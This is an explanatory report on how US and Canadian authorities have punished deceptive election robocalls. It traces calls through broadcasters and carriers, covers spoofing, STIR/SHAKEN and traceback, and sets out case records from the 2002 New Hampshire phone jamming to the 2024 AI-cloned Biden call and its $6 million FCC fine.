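# Enforcement against election robocalls, before and after voice cloning: what it has achieved

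## How a deceptive election call is made and who can punish it

A robocall is an automatically dialed phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as school closure announcements, pharmacy reminders, and political campaigns' requests for votes. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, roughly 13 per person, according to *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

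Since at least the 2000s, some people have used the same equipment to mislead voters. Since 2024, some of these calls have imitated politicians through voice cloning, the use of AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. In January 2024, a message in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice reached thousands of New Hampshire voters and told them to skip the state's presidential primary.

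Governments have mostly responded to deceptive election calls with enforcement after the fact, meaning punishment or liability once someone has made the call. They hope this leads to deterrence, where people don't make such calls because they expect punishment. The other approach is preventive control, a technical or legal measure meant to stop a call before voters hear it. How well either approach can work depends on the route a call takes, because the people who know that a message is false rarely run the phone network.

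### The path of a call

A deceptive election call starts with a client, who chooses the script, the people to call, the start time, and the number that will appear on their screens. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, and its order, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), shows how little else a client has to do. Over one weekend, Kramer emailed a recording, a voter list, a start time and a caller ID number to a contractor, which did the rest.

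The recording may come from the client or from someone else. Cloning has made recordings very cheap to produce. An acquaintance of Kramer's made two versions of the fake Biden message in a day for $150. The person who makes a recording knows what it says, and the company whose software generates the voice also receives the text, but they may not know what the client will do with it. Kramer said that his acquaintance did not know.

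The next company in the chain is the voice broadcaster, which sends a client's recorded message to a list of phone numbers. Before the calls go out, its staff have the client's name, the audio, the list and the caller ID number. Only the client has as much information, so the broadcaster is the company best placed to listen to the message and refuse to send it. The firm Kramer used, Voice Broadcasting, added a closing sentence with an opt-out number to the recording, with his permission, though Kramer later said the company had known nothing of the scheme. Some broadcasters lease their dialing equipment, which adds another company to the chain. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from Life Corp., a firm under the same ownership.

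The call then reaches the originating provider, the phone company that puts it onto the public network. This company can see the account, the numbers dialed, the caller ID number displayed, and the volume and length of the calls. It does not ordinarily hear the recording. Its customer may be the broadcaster or the equipment company, so two firms may separate it from the person who wrote the message.

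US regulators put most of the duty to screen callers on the phone companies that serve them. Know-your-customer rules require these companies to check who their clients are and what they send. According to the law firm Pillsbury's bulletin *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), this means collecting and verifying corporate records, government identification and the addresses from which a customer will call, and scrutinizing high-volume callers more closely. The FCC lets each company choose its method, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency has asked for comment on specifying the steps.

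Vetting customers costs money, and phone companies in this business have little to spare. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) notes that wholesale rates for calls to US mobile phones are below a penny a minute, and billing in six-second units makes short calls even cheaper. Many small internet-based phone companies specialize in this traffic, often with minimal staff, rented servers and online sign-up. In 2024 industry investigators identified 275 providers for the first time.

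Intermediate carriers pass the call along, and each knows which company handed it the call and which company takes it next. They must refuse traffic from any provider missing from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register in which phone companies certify what they do against illegal robocalls. Removal from the register can shut a company down, but it doesn't prevent the first bad call from a company in good standing.

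The voter's own phone company handles the call last, and can block it or label it "spam likely". It decides using calling patterns, lists of numbers that should never place calls, and a digital signature that may arrive with the call. The New Hampshire campaign consisted of 9,581 calls in about an hour on a Sunday evening, which probably gave pattern-detection software little data to work with. The voter who answers is the first person since the broadcaster with a chance to hear that something is wrong.

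### Spoofing and the signature meant to expose it

Spoofing means making a call display a caller ID number that is not the caller's own. It takes no hacking, because the caller's side supplies the number as data that travels with the call. Doctors use spoofing legitimately to show their office number when they call from a personal phone. Deceptive callers prefer local numbers because people are more likely to answer them, which is the reason Kramer gave investigators for wanting a New Hampshire number.

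STIR/SHAKEN is the system US phone companies use to digitally sign calls and vouch for the caller ID. Most large providers had to have it running on their internet-protocol networks by June 30, 2021. The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a notice proposing to fine the company that originated many of the New Hampshire calls, describes how the system works. The originating provider records what it knows about the customer and the number in the data that sets up the call, and signs this information cryptographically. The signed data travel with the call through every carrier to the voter's phone company, which checks the signature against a digital certificate. The certificate, issued under a neutral governance system, establishes which company signed and that it had authority to sign.

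The signed data include an attestation, the level of confidence that the signing company states about the caller ID:

- A, or full: the provider put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- B, or partial: the provider put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- C, or gateway: the provider has no relationship with the caller, as with a call arriving from abroad.

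An A-level signature is reliable only if the provider has verified that the caller may use the number. Under the industry standard, a provider can rely on having assigned the number itself, or on evidence such as a business agreement that the customer may use it. Lingo had relied on a one-page form from 2021 in which its customer, Life Corp., promised to do the checking. The FCC ruled that a provider cannot shift this duty onto its customer with a blanket form. A false A makes the voter's phone company less likely to block or flag the call. *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), by one of the FCC's commissioners at the time, attributes the danger to the combination of a cheap voice clone, someone else's number, and an A-level signature that helped the calls get through the network.

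Call signing has gaps even when the signatures are correct. The Congressional Research Service reports that only about 45 percent of US call traffic was fully signed in early 2026, partly because older, non-internet equipment is still in use. STIR/SHAKEN also covers only routing data, so a caller who lies to voters from their own number still qualifies for an A-level attestation.

### Following a call back

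Traceback means following a call back through each phone company that carried it to find who placed it. It does not depend on the displayed number, so it can work even if that number is spoofed. Kramer apparently did not understand this. According to a sworn declaration by the maker of the fake Biden recording, he said that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies registered with the FCC, traces suspect calls to their source. It opens a case after a credible report, for instance from law enforcement or from an app that collects voicemails, and asks the recipient's phone company which carrier delivered the call. It then asks that carrier the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating provider or a dead end. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company. Since January 2024, every provider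 has had to answer a traceback request within 24 hours. The FCC proposed a fine against the carrier Voxbeam in 2026, and an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq reports that a quick traceback reply reduced the amount by 20 percent.

The FCC told Congress that the group opened 3,606 tracebacks of suspected unlawful robocalls in 2024. In 69 percent of the tracebacks it completed that year, the originating provider warned or cut off the caller, down from 84 percent in 2023. A warning is a mild outcome, and it goes to the provider's direct customer. Tracing the calls from that customer to the client usually takes subpoenas to the equipment company and the broadcaster.

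### What each law requires

Once investigators identify who was behind a call, they must find a law that it broke. No general federal statute forbids lying to voters by phone, so enforcers use laws written for related problems.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. Its rules for home landlines are looser, with exemptions that can cover noncommercial messages such as campaign calls. The enforcer must prove that the call used such a voice and that no consent or exemption covered it. Whether the message was true does not matter, so an honest reminder to vote can violate the TCPA, while a false message to a landline may not.

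On February 8, 2024, the FCC released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, a ruling on how the TCPA applies to AI. The Act does not define "artificial" voice. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and that software imitating a live agent gets no special treatment. Callers who use such voices therefore need prior consent, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it. The existing exemptions still apply. The FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the decision, since a cloned voice remains lawful on a call that the recipient agreed to receive.

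The ruling probably changed less for election calls than it might seem, because a cloned message that is recorded and then broadcast is already "prerecorded", whatever made the voice. It matters more for software that responds in real time. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, federal trial judges have been free to read the statute differently. In the New Hampshire case, the FCC did not accuse either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA, according to the law firm Covington's note *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

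The FCC used the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 against Kramer instead. That law forbids knowingly causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC reads intent to defraud broadly. It must show a false statement of a material fact, knowledge that it was false, and an aim to deceive, but it need not show that any voter believed the message. Harm includes the stream of angry callbacks to the person whose number the caller spoofed. The offense does not require a cloned voice, though the FCC treats one as evidence of intent. A caller who displays their real number does not break this law, even if the message is false.

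The TRACED Act of 2019 strengthened both statutes. It removed the requirement that the FCC issue a formal warning before proposing a fine under the TCPA's robocall provisions. That requirement suited persistent telemarketers but was nearly useless against someone who makes a single batch of calls before an election. The act also gave the FCC four years to act on spoofing, up from two, and four years to act on intentional robocall violations, up from one.

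Two other kinds of law deal with voting itself. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 bars anyone, official or private, from intimidating, threatening or coercing a person for voting or trying to vote. Its text does not mention deception, so a plaintiff has to argue that the lie amounted to a threat or coercion. That is easier when a recording warns of arrest or debt collectors than when a friendly voice gives bad advice. State criminal law can address deception more directly. New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression, which requires knowingly trying to deter someone from voting by deceptive means, and with misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. Prosecutors there had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard of proof than a civil regulator has to meet.

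### From accusation to payment

An FCC fine begins with an investigation by the agency's Enforcement Bureau. The commissioners then issue a notice of apparent liability, which proposes a fine and states the facts, the rule allegedly broken and the amount. The accused may pay or file a written reply asking the FCC to reduce or cancel the fine. If the reply fails or none comes, the commissioners adopt a forfeiture order, the final decision to impose the fine, and the person has 30 days to pay. Some cases, including Lingo's, end early in a consent decree, a settlement with binding conditions.

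The maximum fine for spoofing in 2024 was $14,067 per violation. In mass-spoofing cases the FCC usually starts from $1,000 per call, adjusts for aggravating facts, and multiplies by the number of calls its staff have verified, which may be far fewer than the caller made. The FCC justifies the $1,000 figure by saying that the total both punishes and deters, and that a higher total would be unlikely to do better. It cites one of its own earlier notices for that prediction.

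The FCC cannot sue to collect the fine in a forfeiture order. It refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which decides whether to sue in federal court and pursues only some referrals. If the department sues, it must prove the violation from scratch. The department received Kramer's case on December 3, 2024, more than ten months after the calls.

### Judging whether punishment works

A case can succeed at one stage of this process and fail at the next, so the announcement of a fine shows little about what enforcement achieved. Investigators may identify a phone company that carried the calls but not the person who ordered them. If they do identify that person, a court or agency may not hold them liable. Someone held liable may still receive no sanction, or may not pay the fine.

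The date of each step matters as much as the outcome. A voter who stayed home cannot vote after the election, so only action within hours or a few days protects that election. Slower action can help only by discouraging future callers.

Deterrence, the last of these effects, is the hardest to observe because it consists of calls that nobody made. Few calls in the year after a large fine could reflect fear, better blocking or a dull election, and many calls could reflect cheaper cloning rather than weak penalties. Better evidence is whether the people and companies already punished did it again, and whether new callers started despite having every reason to know how the last one was punished.

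## Case records before voice cloning: prosecutions and penalties from 2002 to 2025

Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, two conservative political operatives, paid for a robocall in the summer of 2020. Over the next five years, Ohio and Michigan prosecuted them, the FCC fined them, and a group of voters sued them in New York, where the state later joined the suit. All four proceedings ended in a penalty or a settlement. Their case shows most fully what enforcement after a robocall had gone out could achieve before voice cloning, and how long it took.

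### The 2020 calls about voting by mail

On August 26, 2020, Derrick Thomas, a retired Detroit firefighter, let a call from an unfamiliar number go to his answering machine. The recorded speaker introduced herself as Tamika Taylor of Project 1599, a civil rights organization founded by Burkman and Wohl. She said that voting by mail would put his personal information in a public database, which police would use to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She also claimed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted mail-voting records to track people for mandatory vaccines. A Michigan election official later testified that all of these claims were false.

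Thomas voted by mail anyway. He also played the message to a local radio station, and the interview led the state attorney general's office to him. Its investigator obtained Burkman and Wohl's emails through search warrants, and the Michigan Court of Appeals' *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman* (2024) quotes them at length. The two men had hired a voice broadcaster, Message Communications, then uploaded the recording and picked the zip codes themselves. They wrote of wanting to "hijack" a "boring" election, and Wohl proposed calling Black neighborhoods in seven cities. They planned two waves of 267,000 calls each, but far fewer seem to have gone out. Michigan Public's *They ran a voter suppression scheme. Now they're sentenced to register voters* puts the total at roughly 85,000, in Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Ohio.

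The day after the first calls, Burkman denied any connection to them and suggested to one reporter that a group tied to the financier George Soros was behind them. The campaign evidently continued despite press attention, since the FCC (2023) dates more of the calls to September 14. When a federal judge asked both men on October 26 whether they had prepared the message and caused it to be sent, they said yes.

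### The New York, Ohio and FCC cases

Only the New York lawsuit produced a remedy before the election. The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation and eight voters filed it on October 16, 2020, under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which allows suits over conspiracies to intimidate voters. On October 28, six days before the vote, Judge Victor Marrero ordered Burkman and Wohl to call every recipient again and say that a federal court had found the first message false and intimidating. He wanted proof of compliance by the next afternoon. Their lawyer sent a letter about the difficulties that the pending criminal charges created. On October 30 Marrero still could not tell whether they had complied, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023). His order came nine weeks after the first call,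 and the correction may not have reached many voters.

The rest of the lawsuit took another three and a half years. New York's attorney general joined it in May 2021, saying that 5,500 New Yorkers were among the people called and seeking $2.75 million, according to Democracy Docket's *New York National Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge*. In March 2023 Marrero ruled without a trial that the calls had violated federal and state civil rights law. The defense had argued that the First Amendment protected the message and that there was no evidence of intent to discourage voting. Marrero found that the calls were a calculated attempt to deter Black voters by playing on their fears.

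The parties settled in April 2024, a week before a jury was due to decide on remedies. Burkman and Wohl accepted a $1 million judgment, which would rise to $1.25 million if they missed the first payments. Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* reports that they would owe $393,000 if they met every deadline, about a seventh of what the state alone had asked for. The Associated Press reports that under the settlement the two men must also submit any future mass election message for review 30 days before the public receives it.

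The Ohio attorney general's consumer protection staff referred Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman to the Cuyahoga County prosecutor on October 13, 2020. Two weeks later, Schultze (2020) reported their indictment on eight counts of telecommunications fraud and seven of bribery. Two years after that, and two weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost's Statement on Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman Pleading Guilty* (2022) announced that each man had pleaded guilty to a single fraud count. In November 2022 a judge gave them two years' probation, six months of GPS monitoring, fines of $2,500 each and 500 hours of registering voters in Washington, D.C.

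The FCC's fine was far larger and rested on the TCPA's consent rule, not on the lie in the calls. The agency explained its method in the forfeiture order, *In the Matter of John M. Burkman* (2023). Ohio's attorney general helped it identify two dialing companies. It subpoenaed their call records, compared the numbers with a database of mobile phones, and found 1,141 calls to mobiles. It then phoned the owners, two of whom signed declarations that they had never agreed to be called. At $4,500 a call, the fine came to $5,134,500.

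Burkman and Wohl replied that the dialing companies had made the calls, that the law on robocalls did not cover political messages, and that the FCC should have warned them first. The commissioners rejected all three arguments. The men had supplied the recording and chosen the places, times and number of calls, and the FCC treats anyone that closely involved in a call as having made it. The TRACED Act had already removed the warning requirement.

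The FCC fined the two men for little more than one percent of the calls. The dialing company had offered Burkman an option to exclude mobile numbers. If he had chosen it, the FCC would have had no basis for this fine, but some 84,000 households would still have heard the message. The June 2023 order set the amount they owed, but it remained uncertain whether anyone would collect it.

### Michigan and the free-speech appeals

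Michigan charged both men in October 2020, little more than a month after the first call, with four felonies carrying maximum terms of five to seven years. The main charge was under an election law against deterring a voter by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device". The defendants asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the law covered only physical threats and that the First Amendment protected the recording's content. The trial judge refused, and the appeals moved back and forth between the state's two higher courts for nearly five years.

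The Michigan Supreme Court settled most of the legal questions in *People v Burkman* (2024), by five votes to two. The majority held that the call was not a "menace", because a menace requires the victim to believe that the speaker will carry out the threat, but the recording warned of what police, creditors and a health agency would do. For a similar reason, the call was not a "true threat", a kind of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The court also rejected the prosecutors' argument that the call fell under the exception for speech that forms part of a crime, because placing the robocall was lawful in itself and only its content made it a crime.

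The majority thought the remaining phrase, "other corrupt means or device", covered the call but could also cover ordinary campaign speeches, flyers and buttons. It narrowed the phrase instead of striking it down. When the alleged crime consists only of speech, Michigan can now punish it if the speech was intentionally false, concerned voting requirements or procedures, and aimed to deter or influence a vote. Two justices objected that this rewrote the statute. They would have ended the case because the callers had neither promised nor threatened to do anything themselves.

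In December 2024 the Court of Appeals applied the new test and ruled that the evidence met all three parts. The hard question was whether the call's warnings about databases concerned a voting procedure. The Michigan Attorney General's *Court of Appeals Upholds Attorney General's Criminal Charges* (2024) quotes Judge Anica Letica's answer that voting by mail is a procedure and that the call attached false consequences to using it. In June 2025 the state Supreme Court refused to hear the case again. In her office's *Michigan Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal* (2025), Attorney General Dana Nessel welcomed the end of what she called "delay tactics". Five weeks after the refusal, Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt.

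On December 1, 2025, Judge Margaret Van Houten sentenced each of them to one year of non-reporting probation. She had indicated the sentence under a Michigan practice called a Cobbs agreement, which lets defendants withdraw their plea if the judge imposes a harsher sentence. Nessel's office took no part in the agreement.

Sixty-three months had passed since the first call, and pretrial appeals took up most of them. Some of that delay should not recur in Michigan, because prosecutors there now have a definition that has survived review. The definition also covers more than the laws on intimidation do, because it requires no threat. A call that politely gave the wrong election date would be a crime if the caller knew the date was wrong and meant to keep people from voting.

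### Earlier cases in New Hampshire, Maryland and Canada

Federal prosecutors had already handled a case without such a law. On election day in 2002, Republican operatives in New Hampshire arranged for hang-up calls to jam the phone lines of Democratic offices and a firefighters' union, which were offering voters rides to the polls. The Bangor Daily News counted more than 800 calls. They carried no recorded message, so they were not robocalls in the usual sense, but their purpose was to keep people from voting.

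Charles McGee, the state party's executive director, admitted the idea was his and served seven months. Allen Raymond, the consultant who arranged the calls, also pleaded guilty. CBS News gives his sentence as three months in prison, and Bangor Daily News as five. James Tobin, a regional official of the Republican National Committee, went to trial, and the jury acquitted him of conspiring against voters' civil rights but convicted him of telephone harassment. Judge Steven McAuliffe sentenced him to ten months in May 2006. JURIST's *Bush campaigner sentenced in New Hampshire phone jamming case* (2006) reports that McAuliffe told him at sentencing that "people in your position need to know they cannot do these things". In *Former RNC New England Regional Director Sentenced* (2006), the Department of Justice promised the same treatment for other illegal election day schemes.

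An appeals court overturned Tobin's conviction, ruling that "harass" meant provoking an emotional reaction in the person called and that jamming a phone line was not enough. Judge McAuliffe then had to acquit him. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *U.S. v. Tobin* (2008), McAuliffe wrote that Tobin had plainly meant to suppress Democratic votes, but that nothing showed that his purpose was to upset whoever answered the phone. He added that Congress could have outlawed phone jamming in unmistakable language, as several states had. Courthouse News reports that the appeals court upheld the acquittal.

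Maryland could prosecute under a state election law, and it won convictions sooner. On election night in 2010, with the polls still open, about 112,000 Democratic households in Baltimore and Prince George's County got a recorded call saying that Governor Martin O'Malley had already succeeded and that they could relax. The campaign of his Republican challenger, Robert Ehrlich, was behind the call. In December 2011 a jury convicted Ehrlich's campaign manager, Paul Schurick, of election fraud and related offenses. He received 30 days of home detention, probation and 500 hours of community service. A different jury acquitted Julius Henson, the consultant who produced the call, of the fraud charges and convicted him only of conspiring to leave out the line identifying who had paid for it. He got 60 days in jail. A federal judge separately ordered Henson and his company to pay about $1 million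 under the TCPA for the same omission.

The Canadian record is similarly split. On the day of the 2011 federal election, thousands of voters in Guelph, Ontario, received a recorded call, supposedly from the national election agency, Elections Canada, that told them their polling station had moved. The caller used a prepaid phone registered to "Pierre Poutine" and a voice broadcaster called RackNine. Investigators charged one person, Michael Sona, a young worker on the local Conservative campaign. In November 2014, a judge sentenced him to nine months in jail but thought he had probably not acted alone.

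Canada's telecommunications regulator penalized callers who failed to identify themselves. In 2012 it imposed a C$4,900 penalty on the Guelph Liberal association for an anonymous call attacking the Conservative candidate. The next year it imposed about C$370,000 in penalties on parties, politicians and RackNine, mostly over calls unconnected with the polling-station fraud. These penalties are easier to impose because the regulator does not have to prove that a message was false or that the caller meant to stop anyone voting. They would not have worked against Burkman and Wohl, whose recording gave their names.

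Another robocall in 2020 was much larger, with press reports putting the number of calls in the millions. In the months before the US election, and again on election day, people across the country received a recording that described itself as a test call and told them to stay home. The FBI said it was aware of the calls and New York's attorney general opened an inquiry, but no charges appear to have followed. Even if the caller had been found, a prosecution might have failed. The message did not mention voting or make any false statement about it, so it would probably not meet the test that Michigan later adopted.

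### The Mackey case and federal law on lying to voters

The clearest test of federal criminal law on voter deception was a social media case. Days before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey, who posted on Twitter as Ricky Vaughn, shared images made to look like Hillary Clinton advertisements that told her supporters they could vote by text message. Prosecutors counted at least 4,900 phone numbers used to text the code. They charged Mackey in January 2021 under the civil rights conspiracy statute, the same one under which the New Hampshire jury had acquitted Tobin. The Reconstruction-era law makes it a crime to agree to injure others in the exercise of a constitutional right, but it does not mention lying.

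A Brooklyn jury convicted Mackey in March 2023, and he received a seven-month sentence that October. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Members of private online groups had shared and refined images similar to those Mackey posted. The judges held that this similarity did not prove a conspiracy, because prosecutors had not shown that he saw the groups' discussions or agreed to a common plan.

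The appeals court did not decide whether the statute covers lies about how to vote, or whether the First Amendment allows that use. The trial judge had said yes to both. A future prosecutor could therefore still try to use the statute this way, but would need evidence of an agreement, so it would not cover a person who invents and sends a false message alone. Counting the case in which Tobin was acquitted, prosecutors have tried twice to use the statute against voter suppression by phone or online, and no conviction has survived.

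### How long sanctions took

The table gives the number of months from the first call or post to the sentence, fine or settlement, and to any acquittal. It uses the date of each decision, not of any payment.

| Conduct | Person or people identified | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire phone jamming, November 2002 | Allen Raymond | Three or five months in prison (reports differ) | 27 |
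| | Charles McGee | Seven months in prison | 28 |
| | James Tobin | Ten-month sentence after 42 months, then acquittal | 63 |
| Maryland "relax" calls, November 2010 | Paul Schurick | 30 days' home detention, probation, community service | 15 |
| | Julius Henson | 60 days in jail | 19 |
| Guelph polling-station calls, May 2011 | Michael Sona | Nine months in jail | 42 |
| "Vote by text" posts, November 2016 | Douglass Mackey | Seven-month sentence after 83 months, then reversal | 104 |
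| Mail-voting calls, August 2020 | Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl | Ohio: probation, fines, community service | 27 |
| | | FCC: $5,134,500 fine | 33 |
| | | New York: $1 million judgment, reducible to $393,000 | 43 |
| | | Michigan: one year's probation | 63 |
| "Stay home" calls, 2020 | Nobody publicly | None | – |

The fastest sanction took 15 months. These figures probably make enforcement look more effective than it is, because only solved cases leave a full record. The callers in the table were mostly campaign insiders or people who paid a vendor that kept files. Burkman and Wohl gave their own names in the recording, and investigators could obtain their emails with a warrant. An anonymous caller with a prepaid phone is more likely to end up in the last row, or to be missing from the table if nobody reports the call. Nobody knows how many such calls there were, so the table cannot show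 the odds of being caught, which matter to a would-be caller at least as much as the size of the penalty.

### Persistence against delay

Prosecutors read the Burkman and Wohl case as proof that persistence works. When the men pleaded no contest, Nessel promised in the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025) to keep pursuing voter intimidation "no matter how long it takes". The record partly supports this view. Burkman and Wohl fought and lost in every forum, Michigan gained a usable law, and the New York settlement lets the plaintiffs see the pair's next election message before voters hear it.

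There is much less evidence that the results would discourage others. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Voter Suppression Robocalls Violated Civil Rights of Black Voters, Court Finds*, a lawyer for the voters hoped the 2023 ruling would be a "strong deterrent". The following year the committee's president called the settlement an "emphatic message", according to Our Time Press' *AG James Secures Relief from Conspiracy Theorists*. Both statements are predictions by the winning side, like the Justice Department's in 2006. Seven months after the FCC's $5.1 million fine became public, someone sent New Hampshire voters robocalls in a cloned Biden voice.

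The record also partly supports the opposing view that mild sentences, years after the vote, lead potential callers to see the risk as tolerable. Four felony convictions in Michigan, with maximum terms of five to seven years, led to probation without any duty to report. McGee, Henson and Sona all went to jail for comparable or smaller schemes, so leniency was not inevitable. The long delay was not inevitable either, since Maryland took less than two years without a long pretrial fight over the statute. Both problems stem partly from the laws prosecutors had to use, because a vague statute can lead to years of appeals, after which courts find a plea deal attractive.

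Burkman's lawyer, Scott Grabel, disputed that the punishment was light. He told the sentencing hearing that his client had a felony record and a substantial civil judgment and had "paid a pretty hard price", as MIRS's *2020 Robocallers Targeting Detroit's Black Voters Sentenced To Probation* (2025) reports. A table of sentences also leaves out the burden of defending cases in four forums over five years, but few people hear about that burden, which limits how much it deters others.

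It is hard to say whether the punishment changed these two men. At the same hearing, Nessel called them "sociopaths" and said she feared the pattern would continue. Van Houten was also worried, but said there was no proof of further misconduct that would let her depart from the agreed sentence. In September 2026, while the men were still on probation, the CBS program *60 Minutes* showed hidden-camera footage of them meeting a felon who wanted a pardon from President Donald Trump. The Advocate's *Pair behind false accusations against Pete Buttigieg caught peddling presidential pardons* (2026) reports that they marketed themselves as pardon brokers. They were still in the business of political influence, though the footage did not concern election calls.

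## The 2024 fake Biden call in New Hampshire: fine, trial and civil judgment

Regulators, prosecutors and voters used much the same tools against Steve Kramer as against Burkman and Wohl, but the case against him looked easier. Kramer publicly admitted to the calls within five weeks. He turned over his emails under subpoena and sat for a recorded interview of more than two hours. Hardly anyone disputed what he had done, so the later arguments were mostly about what the law covered and whether he would pay.

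### The weekend of the calls

The unusual circumstances of the 2024 primary later became a large part of Kramer's defense. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the nominating calendar. The state voted early anyway, despite the party's threat, later dropped, not to seat its delegates at the national convention. Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). His supporters ran a write-in campaign instead, partly through a political action committee whose treasurer was Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

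Kramer was a consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had recently helped Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, get on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer later said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls, and Phillips condemned them, according to Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024).

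On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter ran it through software from ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated speech, and sent back two versions in a little over an hour. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through the payment app Venmo.

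Kramer wrote the script himself. The fake Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, dismissed this as "a bunch of malarkey", and asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election". He added that their vote would make a difference "in November, not this Tuesday". The script never gave Biden's name, but Kramer told investigators he had put in "malarkey" because it was Biden's signature catchphrase.

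Kramer chose the caller ID number by looking up the write-in committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission, where he found Sullivan's name and mobile number. The phone account was in her spouse's name, so some voters saw that name on their screens. Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence to the recording that gave the same number for people who wanted no more calls.

Sullivan's phone began ringing at 6:17 on Sunday evening, two minutes after the robocalls were scheduled to start. She dismissed the first caller. The last of the 9,581 robocalls went out at 7:12, and by about eight o'clock, while she was out to dinner, Sullivan had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. When she returned one, a woman said President Biden had phoned her and asked Sullivan to take her off the list. Sullivan went home and spent that evening and the next day correcting the message for as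 many people as she could.

### How investigators found him

Scanlan (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* that voters had started complaining on Sunday. Sullivan wrote to the New Hampshire attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning, the day before the primary. By that afternoon the attorney general had announced an investigation and the White House had confirmed that the recording was fake. Kramer, meanwhile, texted Carpenter a link to a news story about the calls and told him to keep quiet.

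Investigators traced the calls to Kramer through three companies. By January 31 the Industry Traceback Group had told the FCC that Lingo Telecom had originated some of the calls and that Lingo's customer was Life Corp. A week later Life answered a subpoena by naming Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. Investigators had his name 17 days after the calls, which is quick for this kind of work, but the primary had taken place 15 days earlier.

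The public learned of Kramer's role from Carpenter, who told NBC News on February 23 that Kramer had hired him and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his part that weekend. He told Ramer (2024), a reporter for the Associated Press, that he had meant to send a wake-up call about the misuse of AI and had not tried to change the result.

Kramer tried to hide his role. He paid through his father, and prosecutors later told the jury that he had invented a client's name when emailing one of the companies. He also believed that spoofing made the calls untraceable. But he sent his instructions from his own email to a broadcaster that kept them, so spoofing did little to protect him once subpoenas went out. Someone who opened an account in a false name and paid with a prepaid card would have been much harder to trace.

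### Six million dollars for a false number

The FCC's commissioners proposed a fine on May 23, 2024, four months after the calls. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice, but he never responded to it, so in late September the commissioners imposed the proposed amount.

FCC staff had checked the records of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that all 3,000 displayed Sullivan's number. The commissioners used this sample partly because checking every call takes time. They doubled the FCC's usual fine of $1,000 a call because Kramer had acted deliberately, his conduct was egregious, and he had harmed both voters and Sullivan. The fine for the 3,000 calls came to $6 million. At that rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million, and the legal maximum for the 3,000 verified calls alone was about $42 million.

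The fine was for the false caller ID. The cloned voice counted only as evidence of intent and as a reason for a heavier penalty. If he had displayed his own number, the same recording would not have supported this fine.

Most of the other claims against him would have survived:

| Law | Who used it against Kramer | Would a genuine number have defeated the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | FCC | Yes |
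| New Hampshire voter suppression law | State prosecutors | No |
| New Hampshire law against impersonating a candidate | State prosecutors | No |
| Voting Rights Act, Section 11(b) | League of Women Voters and three voters | No |
| TCPA | League and voters | No |
| New Hampshire law on naming the sender and funder of a recorded political message | League and voters | No |
| New Hampshire law against misrepresenting a call's origin | League and voters | Probably not, since the fake voice also misrepresented the origin |

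The FCC could still have used the TCPA against the calls to mobile phones, as it did against Burkman and Wohl. It fined those two men $4,500 a call, and at that rate about 1,330 calls to mobile phones would have matched Kramer's fine. A caller who displayed a real number and called only landlines might have escaped an FCC fine.

In its order, the FCC called Sullivan's number misleading partly because it had a New Hampshire area code, which Kramer had wanted so that more people would pick up. By that reasoning, an out-of-state caller who rented a local number might also break the law, even though the number was really theirs. Kramer never contested the point, so no court examined it.

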